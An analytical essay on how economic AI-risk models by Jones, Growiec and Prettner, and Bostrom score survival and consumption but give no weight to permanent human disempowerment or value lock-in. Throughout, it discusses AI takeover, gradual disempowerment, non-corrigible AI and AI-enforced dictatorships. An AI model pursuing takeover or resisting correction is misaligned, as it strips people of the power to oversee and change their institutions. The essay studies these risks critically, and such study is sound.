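# Why consumption-based welfare measures miss human disempowerment and value lock-in, and how to correct them

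## What consumption-based welfare measures count

A consumption-based welfare measure scores a society by how much its people consume and how long they live. Economists use such measures to compare living standards between countries and across decades, and more recently to weigh the gains from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) against the chance that it kills everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how large a risk of human extinction a society should accept in exchange for much faster growth. In his models, the value of a future depends on three things: how much people consume, whether humanity survives, and how long individuals live.

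Critics reply that people could do well on all three counts and still have lost something important. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that an objective made up only of consumption, aggregate utility or survival leaves open much of what a good life after advanced AI would contain. Ruan is responding to Jones's work, among others, and would list agency, security and meaning separately. For AI, the most worrying omission is control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a classification of AI catastrophes, describes a future in which humans stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose influence over their civilisation's direction. That future would score well on a measure built from consumption and survival, and higher than the present if people were richer than they are now.

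### The test case

In the test case for this objection, humanity survives, and people consume ten times as much as today and live at least as long, but no human majority can ever again change how things are run. By Jones's figures, an average American now consumes about $40,000 a year, so an average American in the test case would consume about $400,000. Three variants, which differ in who or what took control, cover most of the possibilities.

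In the first, AI systems rule, which does not require a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how firms and governments might hand over one decision after another because AI systems decide better and faster, and because competitors who refuse fall behind. Human labour's share of income drifts towards zero, and people live on capital income, redistribution or a universal basic income. The economy thrives by the usual statistics, while more and more of its activity serves the AI systems' own operations. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment", meaning that people keep their absolute purchasing power but lose their relative weight in economic decisions. They count it as an enormous loss of human potential even if the quality of life never drops below today's.

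In the second variant, a small group of people rules with the help of AI. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how such a regime could last. The rulers train an AI system to understand a constitution, with the goal of enforcing it, and put the system in command of the police and the army. They store copies of it in many places and periodically reload the original to check that its successors still have the same goals. Past dictators died, and they could not lock in their successors' values or rule out revolt. This arrangement removes those weaknesses. The citizens need not be miserable. Forethought thinks they would more likely endorse the regime sincerely, because the rulers would have designed them to.

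In the third variant, nobody rules. Moral change has happened partly because children do not fully adopt their parents' values. Once people can choose the preferences of the AI systems they build, and perhaps of their own children, they may choose preferences that match current norms. Elections could continue, but basic values would stay the same because no majority would ever want to change them.

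### Disempowerment and lock-in

The test case combines two losses that can occur separately. One is disempowerment, in which humans lose effective influence over how their society is run. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes this as the loss of humanity's collective capacity to set, and to reset, the goals that determine its future. Disempowerment comes in degrees, and people can sometimes reverse it, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates the level of human agency at a given moment, rated on a rough scale from 0 to 1, from the probability that humans avoid losing agency permanently. A society could stay near 0 for decades and still recover. Handing a task to a machine does not count as disempowerment as long as people keep a working way to take it back.

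Lock-in is roughly a state in which institutions or values can no longer be changed, whoever or whatever fixed them, but it is hard to define precisely. In an essay, Forethought points out that "a state society cannot escape" would exclude a central case, a ruler who could change their mind but never will. It prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of society becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterwards.

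Human disempowerment and value lock-in can each happen without the other. If AI systems took over every important decision but kept revising their aims, then handed power back a century later, humans would have been disempowered without anything being locked in. Lock-in without disempowerment could happen if two democracies signed a perpetual treaty and built AI systems to enforce it, which Forethought thinks both sides might want in order to avoid the damage a war would do. The treaty would be locked in, but voters in both countries would still decide everything outside it.

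The variants of the test case also differ in who, if anyone, loses power. When AI systems rule, humans as a whole have lost power. When a clique rules, a few humans hold more power than anyone in history and the rest hold none. When only the values are fixed, it is debatable whether anyone has been disempowered, since all citizens have an equal say and would not use it differently. Anyone measuring "loss of control" as a single quantity would have to decide whether this last case counts.

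### From consumption to a score

To turn a future into a number, an economist begins with flow utility, the well-being that a model assigns to one person for one year. In most of this work it depends on consumption alone. Jones uses the standard form

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

where c is consumption, with today's American average set to 1, and ū is a constant. When γ equals 1 the second term becomes the logarithm of c. The number γ is the risk aversion coefficient, and it sets how fast extra consumption loses value. At γ = 1 each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. Above 1, flow utility has a ceiling, and the ceiling is ū. Even infinite consumption cannot lift a year of life past it.

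The formula includes a constant because Jones sets the score of death at zero by convention. Any other number would do as the origin of the scale, but with death at zero, a year of life must score above zero to be better than death. When γ is above 1, the consumption term is always negative, so without a positive constant the formula would rank death above life at every level of income.

Economists infer the size of the constant from what people pay to lower their risk of death. If each of 10,000 people will pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. Jones takes $10 million for a 40-year-old American with perhaps 40 years left, which comes to about $250,000 for each year of life. That is roughly six times a person's annual consumption of $40,000.

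That ratio determines ū. In the model, the value of a year of life is flow utility divided by marginal utility (the well-being that one more unit of consumption brings). Marginal utility at today's consumption is 1 for any γ, so flow utility today must be 6. The consumption term is −1 when γ = 2, so ū must be 7, and it is zero when utility is logarithmic, so ū is 6.

The formula's inputs are less certain than its algebra. Jones and Klenow (2016), in the *Appendix for "Beyond GDP?"*, set the same constant using a value of a statistical life of $6 million for the United States in 2007. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective from March 2026, gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Part of that rise is inflation and part is higher real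 income, so the ratio to consumption has changed less than the dollar value. The formula can also give implausible results at low incomes. With γ = 2 and ū = 7, flow utility is negative below about $5,700 a year, which would make such a life worse than none. Some of Jones and Klenow's parameter values similarly gave negative flow utility to some people in the poorest countries.

In the test case, where consumption is ten times today's level, the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 6.9 with γ = 2, just below the ceiling of 7. It rises to about 8.3 with logarithmic utility and to just under 6.5 with γ = 3. A year in the test case scores higher than a year today, however quickly extra consumption loses its value.

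Welfare for the whole society is the discounted sum of flow utility over everyone alive:

U = ∫ e^(−ρt) N(t) u(c(t)) dt, taken from now to the indefinite future.

Here N(t) is the number of people alive at time t, and ρ is the discount rate, which reduces the weight of later years. At 2 percent a year, a year of life 35 years from now counts about half as much as one today, and one a century away counts about an eighth to a seventh as much. At a given birth rate, lower mortality raises N(t) in later years. In his baseline, Jones sets the discount rate net of births at 1 percent and mortality at 1 percent, which together work like a 2 percent discount rate on each person now alive. With flat consumption and γ = 2, the present scores 6 / 0.02 = 300 per person. The test case, with tenfold consumption, scores 345. If mortality also halves, it scores 460, so the longer lives add more than twice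 as much as the extra consumption.

The last component is the social planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses the option with the highest total welfare. When outcomes are uncertain, the planner weights the welfare of each possible future by its probability and adds up the results. Welfare counts as zero from the moment of extinction. The planner is not a member of the society and has no stake in who governs it.

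### Why economists use such measures

Economists use consumption-based welfare measures because the alternatives are worse for the work they usually do. In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2010) compare France with the United States. In 2005, French output per person was 67 percent of the American figure, and consumption per person was only 60 percent. But the French lived about three years longer, worked 535 hours per person compared with 877 in the United States, and divided their consumption more evenly. To combine these differences into one measure, Jones and Klenow imagine someone who must live as a randomly chosen member of one country or the other. They calculate that this person would be indifferent between the two if American consumption were reduced to 92 percent of its actual level.

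Jones and Klenow's method is appealing because it takes its weights from a single utility function, which they use to calculate how much consumption a longer life is worth. Anyone who disputes the result therefore has to dispute a stated assumption. By contrast, the United Nations' Human Development Index puts income, life expectancy and literacy on scales from zero to one and averages them, and the economist Martin Ravallion criticised indices of this kind as arbitrary "mashups". The data needed for Jones and Klenow's method are also available. They used household surveys to produce detailed results for 13 countries and published statistics to produce cruder ones for 152.

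They acknowledge at the outset that, among other limitations, the measure does not count the direct benefit people get from the natural environment, public safety or political freedom. In the appendix's caveats, they return to the environment and crime and point to attempts to quantify both, but they do not mention political freedom again.

### Equal consumption, equal score

The omission matters little when two countries differ mainly in income and health, but it matters a great deal in the test case. In the formula for U, the only facts about a society that can vary are the number of people alive at each date and what they consume. A twin world with the same consumption, births and deaths as the test case, but where people can still vote out their rulers and rewrite their laws, therefore gets the same score, whatever the values of γ, ρ and ū. A lower discount rate gives more weight to the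 centuries in which nobody can change anything, but the scores remain equal because the loss of control contributes zero in each of those centuries.

Defenders of the approach can fairly reply that it captures powerlessness whenever powerlessness makes people poorer or shortens their lives. Kulveit and colleagues describe a harsher path on which humans can no longer afford land, energy or food, and a planner would count all the lost consumption and every death on that path. The framework can also be extended. Jones and Klenow include leisure in flow utility alongside consumption, and the mathematics would also allow a term for political voice. Jones never offered the AI models as a complete account. *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, a plain-language summary from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports his caution that the results are neither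 predictive nor prescriptive.

The constant ū might already include some of the value of control. It represents whatever makes a year of life worth having beyond the goods consumed in it. Economists infer its size from the choices of present-day Americans, who have elections, courts and the right to criticize both. If part of what these people would pay to stay alive reflects the value of living under such conditions, then ū includes that value. The model then uses the same ū for every future, including those in which these conditions no longer exist.

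## How published AI risk models score a comfortable world without human control

Anyone can check whether a published model gives control any weight, whatever the constant ū contains. The first step is to list everything in the utility function that can vary, along with each end state the model allows and its score. The next is to score the test case and an otherwise identical world in which people can still remove their rulers. If the two scores match, control has no weight in the model, even if the accompanying text discusses it at length. It helps to read the text separately from the equations, because economists sometimes use a word such as "doom" for more outcomes than their equations contain.

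### Jones: faster growth or extinction

In Jones's main model, a society without AI stays on its present course, with consumption growing at 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people dying each year. Adopting AI raises growth to 10 percent, but with probability δ it kills everyone at once. Since extinction scores zero, the planner adopts AI if

U(g₀, m₀) < (1 − δ) · U(g_AI, m_AI),

where g is the growth rate of consumption and m is mortality. Rearranging gives the largest acceptable risk:

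δ* = 1 − U(g₀, m₀) / U(g_AI, m_AI).

To apply the rule, one needs the welfare of a society that grows steadily at rate g. Write r for mortality plus the discount rate net of births, which comes to 2 percent in the baseline. For γ above 1, and with today's consumption set to 1, welfare per person now alive is

U = ū / r − 1 / [(γ − 1)(r + (γ − 1)g)].

The first term is the welfare people would get if flow utility stayed at its ceiling from now on. The second is their shortfall from that ceiling, which shrinks faster when consumption grows faster. At γ = 2 the first term is 7 / 0.02 = 350. The shortfall is 25 without AI and about 8 with it, so the two societies score 325 and 341.7, and the cutoff is 4.9 percent. Growth five times as fast raises the score so little because it can add at most 25 points, the whole shortfall without AI. Even infinite consumption from the first day would raise the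 cutoff only to 7.1 percent.

Longer lives have a much larger effect. If AI also halves mortality, r falls to 1.5 percent, the score with AI rises to 458, and the cutoff rises to 29 percent. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Both change how many years people live, whereas the utility from consumption flattens out as consumption rises.

The table gives his cutoffs for different values of γ. The last column applies his rule to a choice he did not consider, between keeping control with 2 percent growth and moving immediately to the test case, where consumption is fixed at ten times today's level and mortality is unchanged.

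| γ | Flow utility today | Flow utility in the test case | Cutoff for 10% growth | Cutoff for 10% growth and half the mortality | Cutoff for the test case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 1 (log utility) | 6 | 8.3 | 35% | 57% | 16% |
| 2 | 6 | 6.9 | 4.9% | 29% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.5 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.5% |

At γ = 2 the ceiling is 7, so the test case provides nine tenths of the most AI could add to the value of a year of life. A planner who could have the test case for certain would accept at most a 1.4 percent chance of extinction to get a world with unlimited consumption and full human control instead, and would do so entirely for the extra consumption. A planner starting from today's world would accept a 5.8 percent chance of extinction to reach the test case, or 29 percent if mortality also halved there.

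Giving more weight to the distant future does not make Jones's model penalize a permanent loss of control. Jones lowers the discount rate net of births from 1 percent to −0.45 percent. If AI brings infinite consumption but no gain in lifespan, the cutoff at γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction now destroys a more valuable future. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises to 91 percent, and it is the same in the test case with halved mortality. With low discounting, the model counts the centuries in which nobody can change anything as centuries of life near the utility ceiling. The cutoff is this high partly because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so population grows faster forever once mortality falls. In an alternative example with constant births and no discounting, Jones finds that a utilitarian would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction to double everyone's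 lifespan.

These cutoffs come from the 2023 working paper, later published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024). Jones (2025) summarized the journal version's findings in slides for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* as a 33 percent risk with log utility, 2 percent or less at γ = 2 or 3, and 25 percent at γ = 3 if mortality halves. The 33 percent matches a simpler model in the working paper, in which each year of using AI adds 10 percent to consumption and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. In that model, the planner keeps using AI until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, instead of six. With log utility that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the accumulated risk reaches one in three. With γ = 2 it takes four and a half years and the accumulated risk is 4 percent. The summary's "2 percent or less" is therefore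 right for γ = 3 but too low for γ = 2, where the two models give 4 and 4.9 percent, apparently because of loose rounding.

None of this involves control, although Jones mentions it in his introduction, which warns that humans might be "left behind or even annihilated". Only annihilation appears in his equations. His examples of what the analysis omits are spending on safety, the option of waiting until the risk is lower, and the common intuition that a 10 percent chance of extinction is worse than the death of 10 percent of the population.

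His later work on safety spending has the same two outcomes. The slides describe one form of existential risk with a question from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "How do we have power over entities more powerful than us, forever?" The model that follows is about survival. Society spends an amount x on reducing the risk and maximises

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) βV,

where δ(x) is the chance of extinction after that spending, V is the value of the future if humanity survives, and β discounts it. If a statistical life is worth $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's output per head. Spread over two decades, that would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year. How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works, so Jones runs ten million simulations with different values for the risk and for the effectiveness of mitigation.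 The optimal share averages 8.1 percent of GDP, although in a third of the runs it is zero. Jones (2025), in the book chapter of the same title, concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios, even if future generations count for nothing.

At the optimal budget, the utility lost by giving up the last dollar of consumption equals the value of the extinction risk that dollar removes, or u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV. If a project made permanent disempowerment less likely without changing the chance of extinction, δ′ would be zero, and so would the project's optimal budget. Real safety research might well reduce both risks, in which case the planner would fund it for the sake of survival, but the planner would never choose a project because it did more to keep people in charge.

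### Growiec and Prettner: takeover as the best outcome

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider more outcomes. The term p(doom) is AI researchers' shorthand for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. The two economists calculate it from a tree of scenarios with four branching points:

- Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁. By this they mean AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people.
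- If it arrives, it takes over with probability p₂. The AI then makes the most important decisions and humans cannot interfere.
- If it takes over, its goals conflict with human flourishing with probability p₃.
- If its goals start out right, it is non-corrigible with probability p₄, meaning that it does not correct them when circumstances change or the original goals prove mistaken.

The last two branches each lead to doom, so

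p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are one half, p(doom) is about 19 percent. There is a 50 percent chance that transformative AI never arrives, and a 25 percent chance that it arrives but does not take over. The remaining 6 percent is the chance of the best outcome, which Growiec and Prettner call "cornucopia", where the AI takes over, has the right goals and keeps correcting them.

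Growiec and Prettner think Cornucopia requires a takeover because output can grow at the pace of computing hardware only if machines perform every essential task, including the decisions of managers, politicians and generals. If humans kept making these decisions, their slowness would hold back everything else. Growiec and Prettner also expect a takeover to be irreversible, because AI abilities would keep growing much faster than human ones. Cornucopia is therefore a version of the test case, in which people survive and become very rich but can never again overrule the system that governs them. It need not involve value lock-in, since a corrigible AI would keep revising its idea of human welfare, but people could not make it do so.

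To score a future, Growiec and Prettner use

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) u(C(t)) M(t) dt,

where C is consumption and M(t) is the probability that humanity survives until time t. Survival is certain both in cornucopia and in the future without a takeover, and both use the same utility function. They differ only in growth, which is 1.75 percent a year without a takeover and between 5 and 40 percent with one. Cornucopia therefore scores higher for any risk aversion and any discount rate that gives finite totals. The paper justifies the ranking by noting that cornucopia brings faster growth "without incurring any additional costs or risks". That is true only if losing control costs nothing.

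The comparison also omits the future many people would presumably like best, transformative AI with humans still in charge. The scenario tree includes this future and describes its growth as faster than today's, but the welfare calculation does not score it separately. The only future without a takeover in that calculation grows at the historical 1.75 percent, so a planner cannot use it to estimate how much growth to give up to stay in control.

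The text defines doom as "human extinction or permanent disempowerment", but the formulas have no term for being alive and powerless. Misaligned AI scores zero from the moment it takes over, and non-corrigible AI yields ordinary utility until some date T and zero afterwards. So if the AI keeps people comfortable but its goals are not quite right, the test case counts as doom, and the people in it are scored as though they were dead. Applying the survival and consumption terms directly would give the same world nearly the same score as cornucopia. Elsewhere, Growiec and Prettner list the loss of agency and purpose among the side effects that could build up under AI rule, but their equations for such side effects include only a rising risk of extinction.

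A takeover could be bad even by the standards of someone who cares only about well-being. Growiec and Prettner compare an AI that maximises total welfare with one that maximises average welfare and one that considers only the worst-off person. These systems would make very different choices about how many people should exist and how to distribute resources among them. An AI that maximises average welfare might favour a small population, which they point out it could achieve by anything from birth control to killing. They conclude that many people could do badly even under an AI whose goals were right in principle. After a takeover, those people would have no way to object. The score for cornucopia omits this risk because it is calculated as if the AI and the planner maximise the same function.

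In their baseline, Growiec and Prettner set γ at 1.5, the discount rate at 3 percent and growth after a takeover at 30 percent. The planner then accepts a risk of immediate extinction from misaligned AI only if it is below 0.28 percent. (One passage misprints this as 0.0028 percent, but the table and the later discussion give 0.28 percent.) With log utility the planner accepts a risk of up to 45 percent, and with γ = 2 only about 0.001 percent.

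That last figure is thousands of times smaller than the 4.9 percent that Jones finds at the same γ. The slower growth he assumes explains little of the gap. Most of it comes from the utility function. Growiec and Prettner use

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ),

where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. The function has no constant for them to match to what people pay for safety, so everything depends on how far above the minimum people live today. Their published results for γ = 1, 1.5 and 2 all fit a starting value of about 47,000, as if people consumed $47,000 a year and could survive on one dollar. On that scale, and with γ = 1.5, flow utility today is already 99.5 percent of its ceiling. (In Jones's model with γ = 2 it is 86 percent.) There is almost nothing left to gain, so almost no risk is worth taking. If the minimum were $1,000 a year, the same formulas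 would raise the tolerated risk from 0.28 to about 9 percent. The very low tolerance in the baseline is therefore largely a product of the units. The ranking of cornucopia above human control does not depend on them.

Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption the planner would give up for safety. With log utility, 30 percent growth and a 1 percent discount rate, the formula behind their table implies that the planner would give up more than nine tenths of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction.

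At their baseline discount rate of 3 percent, they report 87.5 percent. The planner makes these payments so that the takeover goes well, and would pay nothing to prevent one that was going to go well anyway.

### Bostrom: years of life

The philosopher Nick Bostrom leaves consumption out and counts years of life instead. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He considers only the interests of existing people and sets future generations aside for later work. On average, he assumes, people have 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine could hold everyone's mortality at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, a launch raises life expectancy when

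(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 percent.

Bostrom then adds a weight for the quality of life before AI (q₀) and after it (q₁). With m₀ and m₁ for mortality before and after, the condition becomes

x < 1 − (q₀ m₁) / (q₁ m₀).

Someone who thinks permanent powerlessness would spoil life could express this by lowering q₁, which Jones's formulas do not allow. But doing so makes little difference here. Because mortality after AI is one thirty-fifth of mortality before it, halving the quality of life lowers the threshold only to about 94 percent. If a year after AI were worth a tenth as much as a year today, the threshold would still be 71 percent. It reaches zero only when a year after AI is worth one thirty-fifth of a year today.

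The quality weight has so little effect because the model counts a year of life in the thirty-fifth century as much as one next year. If the 3 percent discount rate that Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper is applied to the same choice, the threshold at equal quality falls from 97 to 44 percent. If life after AI is half as good as today's, launching is a mistake even at zero risk, where the break-even quality is about 56 percent of today's. With an ordinary discount rate, the value placed on human control could therefore decide whether to launch. Bostrom's tables do not test this, because where they combine discounting with a change in quality, they make life after AI twice as good as life now.

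Most of the paper is about when to launch, since waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer. In the basic timing model, the risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and declines at a rate s, while people go on dying at the present rate. The best delay is

t* = (1/s) · ln[ p₀(m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁) ],

or no delay if the formula gives a negative number. For example, if the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work removes 5 percent of what remains each year, the best choice is to wait about nine years and launch with a 32 percent risk of killing everyone. Bostrom goes on to add discounting, diminishing returns to extra years of life, safety tests, and a burst of rapid safety progress once a complete system exists to study. In many of these versions the best policy is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it.

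In Bostrom's model, the pause is worth having only because it makes death less likely. He discusses political power as a possible cost of pausing, since a pause might push development into the military and raise the risk of coups, or enforcing it might require a control apparatus that turns totalitarian. These worries are reasonable, but an AI takeover or a coup after launch would be at least as serious, and it would not change the recommended date if it left people alive and well.

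Bostrom acknowledges this limit. He specifies that his probability of doom refers to human extinction, and adds that the tolerable probability of misaligned superintelligence could be higher, "plausibly as high as 100%", because misaligned AI might not kill everyone. If AI were certain to be misaligned but killed everyone in only half of all cases, x would be 50 percent, well below 97 percent, and the condition for launching would hold. The argument assumes that survivors under a misaligned AI would still get their 1,400 years at something like today's quality of life, so the AI variant of the test case counts as one of the outcomes that make launching worthwhile.

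In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom strongly objects that most of the paper's analysis counts people's well-being and ignores their preferences, including many people's wish that humanity should continue after them. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, though he has no survey to support this. Whatever such a survey would find, he thinks nobody should take such a momentous step without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he points out that the paper never mentions consent. A calculation of expected lifespans gives the same answer whether everyone voted for the launch or a single company decided on it.

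In online discussions of the paper, one critic also pointed out that, if only the life-years of existing people count, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that trade monstrous. Another critic argued that the paper omits a possible outcome in which the powerful align AI to themselves and hold everyone else in permanent servitude. This second objection comes closest to the test case, which is harder to dismiss because the people in it are comfortable.

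Bostrom states in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He replied to critics that the simple model was never meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. It shows only that, under its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk is below that level, and the later models add some of what it leaves out. He also said that he would endorse the focus on existing people only as one part of a more plausible view, not as a complete view. His reply is fair about the 97 percent figure, but it does not address the missing outcome. The later models add discounting, risk aversion and information about safety, but none includes an outcome in which people live long lives that others control.

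### Signs that a model leaves out control

The easiest sign that a model misses the loss of human control is a list of outcomes with only two entries, prosperity and extinction. A longer list is not necessarily better. Growiec and Prettner describe several kinds of failure in detail, but their formulas distinguish them only by when people die. A more informative test is to count how many different scores surviving societies can receive and see what makes those scores differ.

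A model may also contain a quantity that could represent human control but never does. Bostrom's quality weight is one, and Jones's constant ū may be another. A modeller could lower either for a future without human control. If every published calculation keeps that quantity at today's level or raises it, control has no value in the model in practice, even though the algebra would allow it to.

The most useful test of these models is to raise the probability of permanent disempowerment, hold consumption and the chance of death fixed, and see whether the recommendation changes. Jones's risk cutoff and safety budget stay the same, and so does Bostrom's launch date unless someone lowers the quality weight. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the result depends on whether the modeler classifies the added disempowerment as doom, where it counts as death, or as cornucopia, where it has no effect on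 the welfare calculation.

A model that fails this check can still be useful. Jones asked how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. His answer holds when people have the same amount of control over their society in both futures being compared, but not when AI changes who is in charge. Adding a control term to his rule would take one line of algebra, but someone would first have to decide how much less a comfortable life is worth when people have no say in how their society is run.

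## Deciding which losses of control count as catastrophes

Before quantifying the loss of control, an evaluator has to decide which futures involve one and which of those are bad enough to call catastrophes. Most work on this comes from philosophers who study existential catastrophe, the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Their definitions cover extinction and also some futures in which people survive.

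### Definitions of existential catastrophe

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The loss must be permanent, so a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom sorted these risks into four kinds. Bangs are sudden extinctions. In a crunch, humanity survives but never develops into a far more capable "posthuman" civilisation. In a shriek, it does, but achieves only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation evolves until the things people value have almost disappeared.

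A decade later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) rebuilt the list around technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. Humanity can go extinct before reaching it, or survive without ever reaching it (permanent stagnation). It can reach maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed" (flawed realisation), or reach it with good prospects but later ruin them. "Dismally" means that humanity achieves only a small part of the value it could have, and "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly correct this.

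Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, treats every existential catastrophe as a kind of lock-in. The world may be stuck without humans, without civilisation, or in an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation is intact but has "little or no value". According to the EA Forum's entry, Ord divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. An enforced dystopia, such as the one in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, is wanted by only some people, typically the rulers. An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants but nobody can escape by acting alone. In the blogger Scott Alexander's example, everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who refuses, so the rule survives although every citizen hates it. Most people want a desired dystopia. One example is a world that hands all its work to digital minds that turn out to have no conscious experience,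 until nobody is left whose life can go well or badly.

The table shows where each variant of the test case would belong if it qualified as a catastrophe.

| Variant | Bostrom, 2002 | Bostrom, 2013 | Ord, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems rule | Shriek after a takeover by a badly programmed system; whimper after a slow drift | Flawed realisation | Undesired if nobody wanted it; desired if most people are content |
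| A small group rules | Shriek, or crunch if the group stops technological progress | Flawed realisation, or stagnation if progress stops | Enforced, or desired if the rulers have shaped citizens to approve |
| Nobody rules, but values never change | Shriek, or crunch if the values block progress | Flawed realisation, or stagnation if progress stops | Desired |

Whether the test case qualifies depends on the standard of comparison. A world of long, rich lives seems to have more than a little value. But the EA Forum entry points out that a classical utilitarian might call it a dystopia if everyone lived forever like the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries, because far better worlds were possible. That description closely fits the test case, and it would also fit a democracy whose voters chose to keep the same standard of living forever. By contrast, if AI rulers whom no human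 could overrule filled the galaxy with excellent lives, Bostrom's 2013 definition would not count this as a catastrophe, because by "humanity" he means Earth-originating intelligent life, not the human species. These definitions measure lost value, so under them a loss of control matters only if value is lost with it.

A partial exception comes from *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023), which distinguishes definitions based on a loss of expected value from those based on a loss of potential. A democracy that will almost certainly stagnate has about the same expected value as a regime that cannot avoid stagnating, but only the democracy has the potential to do better. An evaluator who wants the list of catastrophes to reflect control at all therefore has a reason to prefer definitions based on potential.

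### The argument from dependence

An evaluator can assign a probability to a coup or a takeover because each is a distinct event. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a loss of control without any such event, and without any AI system disobeying its instructions. Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that markets, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, although they are not inherently bound to. They argue that these institutions serve people partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but mostly because the institutions cannot function without people.

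In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who may refuse an order to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Culture also depends on people, since an ideology that destroys its followers tends to disappear with them.

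If AI systems do the work instead, each of these ties weakens. A strike achieves little when the employer can replace the strikers. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, as in some oil states. An automated police force does not refuse orders, and it may be able to predict a protest and prevent it. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, such as making entertainment as addictive as possible, AI systems can pursue the reward more effectively than people did.

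The ties also depend on one another, so repairing one can weaken another. The natural remedy for lost wages is for the state to pay everyone an income from AI profits. But citizens would then depend on the state for income just as it stopped needing their taxes, which would give it economic leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that if the economy, the state and culture all drift in the same direction, people end up unable to influence any of them.

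Kulveit and colleagues respond to the objection that people would notice a loss of control and stop it. They argue that competition penalises holding back, and that the companies gaining from automation can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and persuasion. They also respond to the objection that institutions check one another, arguing that influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry, for instance, used its money for decades to shape public policy and popular attitudes. These arguments show that the usual safeguards could fail, but not how likely that is.

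The argument may also exaggerate how much political power depends on being needed. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them, in large part because they vote. A defender could correctly answer that pensioners live among workers whose taxes and cooperation the state does need. But no democracy has ever had to manage without such workers, so nobody has observed the situation the argument describes. Citizens might also gain new means of control as they lose the old ones. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that could represent people's interests at machine speed. They think such measures are worth pursuing but say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing disempowerment.

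A gradual loss of control is hard for an evaluator to classify because it does not happen on a particular date. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking indicators such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the complexity of legislation, and the role of AI in the security forces. They do not specify at what level of these indicators human influence becomes critically weak. An evaluator whose model needs a yes-or-no entry for disempowerment must choose that level, and the model's probability of catastrophe will depend on the choice.

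### How a loss of control could become permanent

People have recovered from most losses of political control in history. A regime with a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling each year has only even odds of lasting 700 years. To have even odds of lasting a million years, it would need to cut that annual chance to about seven in ten million. So even a strong government would not achieve lock-in unless it overcame disloyal subordinates and foreign rivals, as well as the mortality, succession and revolt that limited past dictators.

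Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, whose definition of lock-in Forethought adopts, argue that advanced AI would make lock-in technically feasible. AI-run institutions like those Forethought describes could pursue the same values for millions of years or longer. Automation would also make a dictator less dependent on human loyalty. A would-be dictator has always had to win over enough officers and officials to seize power, and then keep them loyal. If AI systems fill those posts, a coup needs few human accomplices, and the same systems then protect the winners against the next coup.

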